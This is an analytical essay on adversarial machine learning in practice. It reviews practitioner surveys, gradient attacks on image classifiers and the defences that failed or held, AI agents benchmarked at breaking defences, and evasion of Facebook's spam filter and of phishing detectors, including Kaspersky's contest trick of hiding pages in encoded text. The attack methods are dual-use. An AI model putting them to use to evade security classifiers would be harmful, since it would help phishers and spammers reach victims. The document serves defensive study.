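If ignorance were the main reason teams do not defend their models, people who know more about attacks should be more concerned about them. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. Concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security (p = 0.017 and 0.035 for two measures), but its association with a background in machine learning was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.101 and 0.056). The p-value is the chance of seeing at least as strong a pattern if there were no real link.

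Twelve people are too few to support that contrast. Suppose five of six respondents with a security background are worried, and none of the six without one are. Fisher's exact test, which Kakkad and colleagues used, then gives a p-value of 0.015. If one of those five had answered differently, the p-value would be 0.061, and the link would no longer be significant. Ten of the 12 people in the study had worked with machine learning, which left only two to compare them with. Kakkad and colleagues also describe the study by Boenisch and colleagues as interviews with 72 people, but it was a questionnaire with 83 respondents.

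The survey by Grosse and colleagues provides a more reliable comparison. The 40 respondents who claimed knowledge of adversarial machine learning were more concerned about the attacks than the other 99, and their organisations had taken more precautions. Respondents who knew more about machine learning in general were also more concerned, but only about evasion and membership inference. The precautions included documentation and incident response plans, so taking more of them does not necessarily make a model more robust. Grosse and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since people who are worried about an attack have a reason to read about it.

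However, the better-informed respondents had not reported significantly more incidents. If many attacks went unnoticed because respondents lacked knowledge, one would expect the better-informed ones to report more. The survey recorded only 24 incidents of any kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no sign of a large number of attacks that only experts notice.

### Ignorance or sound priorities

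The incidents reported in these studies suggest that practitioners are correctly putting other risks first, not that they are ignorant of a real one. Respondents could describe more data breaches and ordinary attacks than attacks on models, and a company with one open security post can reasonably use it for work on phishing. Many models have no outside users, and some learn only from data that the company collects itself. There is also an economic case for giving attacks on models a low priority. A later survey of 271 practitioners examined what real attackers can access.

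But a team can give a risk lower priority only if it has considered it. Nearly half of the participants in the Mink study had not heard of attacks on models, and none monitored for them. Without monitoring, a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that no attack has occurred, since membership inference, unlike a flood of spam, may look like a customer making ordinary queries. The reasons P08 and P15 gave for feeling safe both rested on a misunderstanding of how the attacks work.

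Practitioners worry about some attacks that have caused few known incidents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners put prompt injection at the top of the August 2026 edition, as they had in earlier years, although relatively few recorded incidents involved it. A high ranking does not mean that teams defend against the risk, as the 28 organisations in 2020 had already shown. But it does suggest that a short list written for developers by people in their own trade can reach an audience that research papers do not.

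Many of the teams in these studies were probably right to give attacks on models low priority, but few had done the work to know whether they were. That depends largely on who can send inputs to the model and who can add to its training data. The answers differ between the company with its own clinical studies and P15's employer, whose models anyone with access to the interface could probe. A team can answer both questions in a meeting, without reading a paper on adversarial examples, if the people who build the model and the people who secure the company both attend.

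## Image classifiers and the defences that failed or held

Serban and colleagues claimed that all defences against adversarial examples had been breached, citing a 2020 survey that Serban had co-written. Image classifiers are the best test of this claim because researchers have published so many defences for them. Most of the defences that outside researchers attacked failed. Two kinds, adversarial training and certified defences, did not fail in the same way, so the claim was already too strong in 2021. But both require a lot of computation and cover only narrow kinds of attack.

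### The attack as a mathematical problem

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, and the model has to choose among ten classes such as "truck". Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture so that the loss goes up. If x is the picture, y its correct label and L the loss, the attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

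maximise L(x + d, y), where no entry of d is larger than e in either direction

The limit e is a rough substitute for the largest change a person would not notice. Researchers usually set e to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which is about 3 percent of the range when colour values run from 0 to 1.

Why would such a small change matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest kind of model, a linear one, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by e and raises every input that has a negative weight by e. Every input then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is e times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture and an average weight size of 0.01, that is:

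8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Suppose the model labels a picture "truck" when the score is above zero, and a photograph of a truck scores 0.5. The attack lowers the score to about −0.46, so the model misclassifies the picture. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.01 and each input moved up or down by e at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than under the attack.

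An attacker can treat a deep neural network as linear close to a given picture, even though the network as a whole is not. The gradient, which training software already computes, shows how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by e in whichever direction raises the loss. With a large e of 0.25, this single step made one network misread 89.4 percent of handwritten digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that deep networks are less linear in the direction of this attack than in random directions, so the linear argument explains simple models better than deep ones, although the attack works on both.

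A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the picture in many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the picture back whenever the total change exceeds e. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A better attack may fool the model on pictures where PGD failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

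### Thirty broken defences

By 2017, after several failed attempts to make models classify altered pictures correctly, some researchers were trying to detect those pictures instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detection methods and evaded them all. One method used a second neural network to tell altered digits from genuine ones, and it caught 98 percent of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra class for "altered", and searched for pictures that the function would classify as a chosen wrong digit rather than as altered. The search succeeded every time, and the changes were only about 10 percent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model.

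An attack like this, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, is called an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, built adaptive attacks against nine defences from a single leading conference. All nine papers had reported robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Six of the defences failed completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated all 13 of the newer defences they selected, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

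Attacks in the three studies broke 30 of the 32 defences at least in part. The 32 were not a random sample, so this is not a failure rate for the whole literature. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, picked defences that illustrated different ideas. They also set out to show that the published figures were too high, which is easier than reducing accuracy to zero. Still, most of the 13 defences they tested added no robustness.

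These defences had passed peer review with good test results, usually because of gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the defence makes the gradient useless for finding them. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of a few levels before the model sees the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails, and the researchers report a high robust accuracy.

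Athalye and colleagues got round the rounding step by applying it as usual but computing the gradient as if it had returned the picture unchanged. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. Other defences altered each picture at random, so that every gradient pointed in a different direction, and the attackers averaged over many random draws to recover a useful one. A third group processed the picture in such long loops that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, so the attackers rewrote the problem in other variables. Tested without adversarial training, four of the seven defences that masked gradients ended at 0 percent accuracy under attack.

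By 2020, researchers were testing their defences for masking, but Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that did not correspond to fooling the model, so it could fail even if it found the maximum. The attacks that broke these defences used only well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Reviewers had missed these flaws in testing, so an engineer reading one of the papers had little hope of noticing them.

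### Adversarial training

One of the two defences that survived in 2018 came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The other was a close relative of it. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the average loss small after the worst allowed change to each picture:

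minimise, over the weights, the average of [ the maximum of L(x + d, y) over all allowed d ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from above, and the engineer's problem is wrapped around it. For CIFAR-10, training repeats the following loop:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and shift each one to a random point within the limit of 8/255.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each towards a higher loss, pulling back any value that goes over the limit.
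3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on these altered pictures, keeping the correct labels.
4. Start again with new pictures and new attacks, because the old attacks were aimed at the old weights.

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so the loop takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

Training with seven steps addresses a weakness of one-step training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on their one-step attack and reduced its error rate against that attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large e, a network trained this way learns to handle the narrow set of changes that one step produces and has no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, because some of the small networks they trained against PGD gave the same answer for every picture.

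With ordinary training, their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2 percent of images correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack they tried. A year later, Athalye and colleagues measured 47 percent under their new attacks, which therefore had not broken the defence. Accuracy was much higher, at about 86 percent, when attackers could not see inside the model and built their attack on a separate, ordinarily trained copy of the network. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, from 99.2 to 98.8 percent, and accuracy was 89.3 percent under attack with a much larger limit of 0.3.

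If the training loop found the true worst change every time, a low loss would prove that no allowed change could fool the model on those pictures. PGD finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were very similar. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Nearly a decade of attempts has supported that conclusion.

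Adversarial training also protects a model only against the kind of change used in training. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than a limit of 8/255 allows. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training also scales poorly to larger models.

### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given picture. Proving this directly for a large network takes far too much computing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by treating the network as a closed box and taking a vote:

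1. Train a network on pictures with random noise added, so that it learns to classify noisy pictures.
2. For each new picture, make many copies, add fresh noise of strength σ to each, and have the network classify them all.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.
4. For a certificate, use 100 copies to guess the winning class. Then use 100,000 new copies to work out a share p that the winner's true share almost certainly exceeds (the risk of error is 0.1 percent).
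5. If p is above one half, no change shorter than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, turning 0.90 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.64 when the winner has 90 percent of the vote and 1.16 when it has 99 percent. The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A change of length 1 can alter one pixel value by all 255 levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

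The proof uses the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around the original picture and the changed one. Changing the picture by d moves its cloud by d, so if d is short compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap and the winner can't lose many votes. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible network has a flat boundary between classes, at right angles to d. Even for that network, the winner's share falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |d|/σ), which is above one half whenever d is shorter than R. The argument applies to any network, however it works, so a cleverer adaptive attack cannot break it.

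The certificates are modest in practice. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Radius | Pictures both correct and certified | Accuracy of the same model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An attacker who changes every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture by 4/255, the usual limit in ImageNet tests, makes a change of length 6.1. A person would barely see this change, but its length is twice the largest radius in the table.

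*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, mentions a "Shadow Attack" that breaks certified defences. Such an attack has to work outside the terms of the theorem behind the certificate, for instance by changing the image by more than the certified radius, so it does not refute the theorem. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, so a model that mistakes a wolf for a dog may do so with a large certified radius.

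Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds in 2019. Newer hardware is faster, but certification still requires running the network 100,000 times. A product could skip the certificate and use only the vote. With 100 copies, the vote took 0.15 seconds but gave no answer for 12 percent of ordinary pictures. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 percent. An attacker can also aim for a close vote so that the system gives no answer, so someone has to decide how to handle those pictures.

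### The price in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each of three tests. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes instead of 10.

| Test | Limit on each colour value | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model |
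|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All three models come from the 2024 MeanSparse project, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. Researchers do not entirely agree on which model leads it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, and *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a model with 70.69 percent as the state of the art.

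The CIFAR-10 record is far above the 2017 figure of 45.8 percent, but an attacker still succeeds on about a quarter of the pictures. That matters most when the attacker can choose the picture, because someone with a hundred suitable photographs will almost certainly find one that works, even though any particular photograph may well fail.

The last column of the table overstates the loss of ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. Bunzel also compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same one. A service that sorts a million photographs a day would make 76,000 more mistakes daily with a 7.6-point loss, even if nobody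 attacked it.

Papers on defences seldom report what an ordinary model would have scored, so a manager who reads that a defended model reaches 84 percent cannot tell whether the defence lowered the score by 2 points or 10. Bunzel points out that a loss of 2 points might be acceptable in exchange for the protection, while a loss of 10 might make the model unusable. This omission is an obstacle to applying the research, and researchers could remove it by including the ordinary model's score in each paper.

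### Testing whether a defence works

Gradient masking still misleads people. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have shown that the original evaluation of this recent defence was untrustworthy. One of the tests plots the loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes, and it became much smoother when the researchers switched off the defence's randomness.

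Gradient masking can appear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested models that read marked ballots. Some were so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero. The standard attack failed as a result, and the models looked robust although nobody had defended them. The attack worked with a different loss function.

Some newer defences have done better. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress a picture and rebuild it before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. One failed under adaptive attacks. Others, which rebuild the picture in realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy, and the researchers saw no sign that masking explained this. Given how earlier defences fared, it would be sensible to wait until other people have attacked these too before relying on them.

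A model's measured robustness can differy several-fold depending on the attack used to test it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared attacks that alter only a few pixels. On the CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, two of these attacks left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as a stronger set of attacks did. If the stronger set left 10 percent of images correctly classified, the weaker attacks would leave 18 to 58 percent, and a team that ran only the weaker ones would greatly overestimate its model's robustness.

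Auto-ART is a framework that automates some of this testing. It first screens a model for masked gradients, partly by checking whether black-box and white-box attacks give suspiciously different results, and then runs the main test using several measures of how much an input has changed. Tools like this can catch known mistakes, but Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack.

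*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences for image classifiers. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and a defence counted as broken if the attack cut accuracy to below half its normal level. The agent had to get the defended model running, make it possible to compute gradients through it, try a one-step attack, and extend that to PGD. The best agent on real research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first step for 31 of 51 defences and the last for 11. On 24 tidier versions written as exercises for students, an agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

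These results date from March 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so 11 of 51 is not a limit on what they can do now. Even then, the results showed that software could adapt some attacks without an expert. Some of the 51 defences already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. If current agents are good at this task, a team without a specialist could use one to attack a defence properly for a few dollars before relying on it.

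Carlini and colleagues also produced some of the best evidence on whether the literature is hard to apply. They collected 211 varied papers that proposed defences and had public code, spent a few hours trying to run the code for each, and succeeded with 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and the researchers stress that this does not make the papers wrong. But a practitioner with a deadline would have given up on most of them before finding out whether the defence worked.

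### Where an engineer could use these defences

Adversarial training is usable today. The method is public, the training loop is short, and the trained model runs as fast as any other model of its size. It makes most sense when the pictures are simple, outsiders supply them, and a successful attack would do far more harm than a few extra mistakes. It suits reading handwritten digits on cheques, since it lowered accuracy on digits by only 0.4 points. It might also suit a ballot reader, if the builders check that the test results are not caused by rounding errors.

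Randomised smoothing suits products that handle few pictures and have people to review uncertain results. An online identity check, for example, could run each photographed document through the network 1,000 times and send those with close votes to a clerk. The method is a poor choice for a camera that has to react within milliseconds.

Neither defence is much use when the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Someone who uploads a banned photograph can crop it, draw on it or add a border. A thief who wants to get past a bank's fraud filter changes the amount and the time of a purchase, and a limit of 8/255 per pixel means nothing there. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reached a similar conclusion after examining machine learning systems with millions of users, with full access to the code and models. They judged that most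 of the relevant attackers either could not make tiny changes to the input or had no need to limit themselves to tiny changes, so the known defences gave no guarantee against the likeliest attacks. (How often attackers use computed changes at all is a question for the cases of deployed filters.)

They also noticed that their own attacks rarely worked the first time, even with complete knowledge of the system, so they suggested that a system stop responding to a user who sends several bad inputs in a row. For video, they suggested checking for predictions that change from one frame to the next, because physical adversarial objects tend to fool a model in only some frames. Neither measure requires retraining the model or reduces its accuracy on ordinary images.

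For many teams, the attacks will be more useful than the defences. Running PGD against a model shows how easily it fails, and Athalye and colleagues list ways to check that the attack is working. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. Raising the limit on how much the attack can change a picture should make it succeed more often. With no limit, it should succeed on every picture, because it could replace each one with a picture of something else. If it doesn't, the test is faulty and its results can't be used to judge the model.

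## Facebook's spam filter and a commercial phishing detector

The attacks that broke most defences for image classifiers follow a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include academics and employees of Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence, looked for signs of such attacks on Facebook's spam filter, on a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords), and in a contest to evade similar detectors. They found that attackers got past machine learning with tricks such as blurring a logo, and found no clear case of anyone computing a gradient.

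### Four layers at Facebook

Research papers on evading spam filters usually assume that a single classifier inspects each post and that the spammer sees its decision immediately. Under these assumptions, a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link could keep altering the picture until one version passes.

Facebook's filter has four layers, and the spammer has to get past all of them:

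| Layer | What it checks | What might give the spammer away |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting | Hundreds of requests a minute |
| Access | Whether the user came by the account or permission to post honestly | A fake or stolen account |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's | The same link sent to hundreds of strangers |
| Application | Whether the content breaks the rules | Nudity in the picture |

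The first three layers mostly apply well-known security practice, and parts of them may not use machine learning. The automation layer covers the most traffic because it also checks visitors who only read pages without logging in. It blocks scripts that query the system many times in a short period, which makes trial and error harder for attackers.

The activity layer works because spammers have to post far more than ordinary users do. Very few people who see an advert for fake Ray-Bans buy a pair, so each post earns almost nothing. A spammer who posted rarely and imitated a normal user would be harder to spot, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few to try, because imitation takes a lot of work and each post would still earn very little.

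Content classifiers come last because they handle violations that the other layers can't detect. Ordinary people with genuine accounts also post nudity, hate speech and offers of guns, and only the content shows that these posts break the rules. If the first three layers have removed most of the professional spam, the remaining violations are mostly small-scale ones of this kind. The deep learning models that researchers usually attack belong to this layer, which Facebook regards as its last line of defence.

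A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. If Facebook rejects a picture because the account looks fake, a spammer who blames the nudity classifier might try ten altered versions from the same account and fail each time without learning anything about the classifier. Facebook also has a response layer, which decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) or wait and see, so the same post can get different responses at different times. A spammer trying to improve a picture step by step needs to know whether each change helped, but often can't tell from Facebook's response.

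A calculation with invented numbers shows how much layers can help. Suppose that each layer, tested alone, would let half of all spam through. If the layers' mistakes were unrelated, the share that passed all four would be:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 percent

The spammer would need 16 attempts on average for each post that got through, and might lose an account with each failure. If better training halved the share of spam that fools the content classifier, the share that gets past every layer would fall to about 3 percent. Halving the share that passes any other layer would have the same effect, so Facebook could work on whichever layer was cheapest to improve.

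But the layers' mistakes are probably related. A spammer who hijacks a ten-year-old account and types every post by hand may look genuine to all of the first three layers. In the extreme case, half of all spam comes from experts who pass every layer and half from beginners who fail every layer, so the whole filter lets through half of the spam, the same as any single layer. Facebook's layers also share information, which reduces the amount of spam that gets through. If an account looks suspicious at the access layer, but not enough to block, the activity layer can allow it fewer actions. The true figure could be well above or below 6 percent, and Apruzzese and colleagues give no pass rates that would settle it.

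Their account comes from inside the company and describes the filter's design but not how much spam it stops. It does show that a picture can fool the nudity classifier and still never appear on Facebook.

### One hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to find out whether real attackers use adversarial examples. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a leading security company, unnamed in the paper, about its phishing detector.

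The phishing detector uses several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare pages visually and look for input forms, among other tasks. Together they produce a confidence score. The system blocks or allows clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to human analysts. Phishers get little feedback from it. To see a result, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own phishing page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

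The researchers considered only pages linked to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The rest had simply looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo. On the 100 pages, the researchers counted these tactics:

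| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined tactics. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read text in a picture, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Anyone with ordinary image software can apply them in a few minutes without knowing how the detector works.

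These pages may well be adversarial examples in the broad sense, since someone apparently altered them to make a model misclassify them. Yuan, Hao and colleagues use the term "real-world adversarial phishing webpages" in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* Apruzzese and colleagues doubt only that anyone computed the alterations.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* acknowledges that it can't prove the claim in its title. A blurred logo can look the same whether the phisher guessed or ran an algorithm, and the only way to be certain would be to ask the phisher. The paper's conclusion is therefore more cautious than its title, allowing that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients".

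The choice of pages is a further weakness, because a very good adversarial example would make the detector confident that a phishing page was genuine, and the page would never reach the analysts or the researchers. Changes as small as those in research on image classifiers would also be hard to see in a screenshot. The study is good evidence that simple tactics cause trouble for a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that computed ones are rare. The researchers have published the 100 pages, so others can check their classifications but not the pages they left out.

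### A contest that counted queries

A 2021 contest shows why the number of queries, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes, can mislead. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organiser's own account, contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and tried to get each one past seven detectors. They could rewrite a page's code as long as it looked the same in a browser. A page evaded a detector if the detector put the probability of phishing below 10 percent. Each evasion earned one point, for a maximum of 70, and ties went to the entrant with fewer queries. Submitting all ten pages used 70 queries.

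Four of the nine entrants achieved a perfect score. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the dates of their submissions from the organisers:

| Place | Queries | First and last recorded submission | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 and day 42 | 2 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 and day 41 | Unknown |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 and day 12 | 1 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 and day 42 | Unknown |

The winning attack used 47 percent fewer queries than the third-placed one and 97 percent fewer than the fourth, but it took more time than the third-placed one. The two winners finished after 42 days, and the third-placed entrant, working alone, finished after 12. The winners therefore took 84 person-days, seven times the third-placed entrant's 12. These figures count days since the contest began, and nobody recorded hours of work. Counting only from each entrant's first recorded submission to the last, the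 winners took 24 person-days, three times the third-placed entrant's 8. The fourth-placed team had automated its queries, so its attack may have taken the least human effort of the four even though it used the most queries.

The winners, who worked for the security company Kaspersky, used few queries because the rules rewarded it. They write that they first considered model stealing, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. The dates don't quite fit this story, since the leader reached 343 on day 41 and Kaspersky had made a submission on day 31. But everyone could see the score of 608 from day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that without that score, the top two would probably not have succeeded with so few queries.

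Kaspersky's team relied on what it knew about phishing, and on luck:

1. They hid a large piece of Wikipedia text in a phishing page. This fooled three of the seven detectors.
2. They turned the page's code into numbers and hid those in invisible image tags, with a script that rebuilt the page in the visitor's browser. This fooled four.
3. They guessed that the other three detectors were reacting to an unusual mix of characters, so they scattered the numbers among verses from the Bible. Nine of the ten pages now fooled all seven detectors.
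4. The tenth page had become too large. In the last hours they switched to a more compact encoding, and that page passed too.

The team wrote that it "did not employ any adversarial ML techniques per se". Ryan Reeves, who came third, used a similar trick. According to CUJO AI, he went down a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven detectors accepted, Adobe's home page, and then hid the phishing page inside a copy of it.

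Making more queries didn't guarantee success. One entrant made 110,222 and scored 3 points, while CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about how the detectors worked, had needed about 5,000 for a perfect score. A year later the organisers stopped counting queries, and CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports that the winner of the phishing track still hadn't made the most queries.

A query count is useful if one also knows what an attacker risks with each query. In the contest, extra queries only meant a worse position in a tie. On Facebook, a spammer can lose an account after a failed attempt, so an attack that takes weeks to prepare but needs few attempts might be worth the effort.

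Another Kaspersky team did compute gradients, in the same contest's malware track, where entrants had to disguise 50 malicious programs without changing what they did. According to Kaspersky, the team trained a neural network on a public dataset that the other contestants had probably used too. The team used the network's gradients to find changes that made the malicious files look harmless, and the altered files also fooled models with quite different designs that it had trained on the same data. But five of the contest's six models still detected them, and the sixth was bad at detecting malware anyway. The team got further by making each malicious file resemble a harmless Windows file, which required detailed knowledge of file formats. It finished sixth because some of its altered files failed the contest's checks that they still behaved as before.

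The apparent failure of gradients here may not generalize, because the contest's models were unusual. They often classified ordinary programs such as Notepad as malware, and the model that won the defence prize misclassified most of the clean files the team tried. Flagging nearly every file makes a detector hard to fool, but also impractical to use.

The 2020 malware contest better shows how far a simple trick can go. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning defence stopped 77 percent of the malware that attackers submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their files past every detector by embedding the malware in another program.

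### What phishers have done since

All of these cases date from 2022 or earlier and concern security products, and the attackers were either contestants or people whose work a company had noticed. The cases support the view that a team should deal with simple tricks before computed ones. They provide little evidence about attackers with other motives, such as someone trying to mislead a medical scanner.

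Phishing has since become more elaborate, judging by *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues. They studied malicious emails that staff at five companies reported between January and October 2024. Every email had passed the companies' automatic filters, and 1,551 led to a live phishing page.

The attackers' median phishing domain was about 24 days old when the emails arrived, probably because filters distrust new domains. Of the 1,267 messages that aimed to steal login details, 74.4 percent led to a page protected by Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that websites use to keep bots out. The scanners that check links for security companies are bots too, so they may never reach the fake login form that a human victim sees. At least 270 messages had long random text after the fraudulent request, which may have diluted the suspicious part. Another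 35 contained QR codes with stray characters before the web address. Phones ignored these characters, but two of three leading email security products missed the link.

One of the tricks resembles an adversarial example. On 167 pages, a script shifted every colour by 4 degrees on the colour wheel. This subtle change could throw off a tool that compares a page's appearance with that of the genuine page. But the attackers used the same shift every time, which doesn't require computing a gradient.

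Making the model more robust would do little against most of these tactics, because they keep the phishing page from reaching the model. In *Inside the Phishing Reel*, Favoretti, Dantas and Pereira likewise argue that classifiers have improved but depend on programs called crawlers to fetch pages, and that phishers can easily redirect these crawlers.

Boulila and colleagues couldn't see how the filters worked, so they can't tell which trick got a message through. Their sample leaves out unreported phishing and differs too much from the 100 pages from 2022 for a comparison to show a trend, but attackers in 2024 were doing more than blurring logos.

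Generative AI has made some of this work easier. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found that AI now generates more than half of spam emails. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use it to remove typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies".

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a language model wrote each person an email based on information it had found about them online. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, and personalising them cost very little. Attackers seem to have been slow to adopt this technique. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with real ones from a database of reported phishing. The real emails scored 8.6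 percent for personalisation, against 75 to 92 percent for the AI-written ones.

That may be changing. EvilTokens, a criminal service that costs $600 to $1,500, uses AI to write a different lure for each victim. Its attacks rose 1,380 percent in early 2026 from the previous year, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026), which drew on a report by the security company Huntress. The percentage means little without the starting number, and Huntress sells protection against such attacks. Proofpoint's warning in The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) calls for similar caution because Proofpoint also sells security products.

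This affects the economic argument for why phishers don't compute gradients, though it isn't evidence that they have started to. In a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, not computing an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. A service that writes a new lure for every victim makes variety much cheaper, at least in the text.

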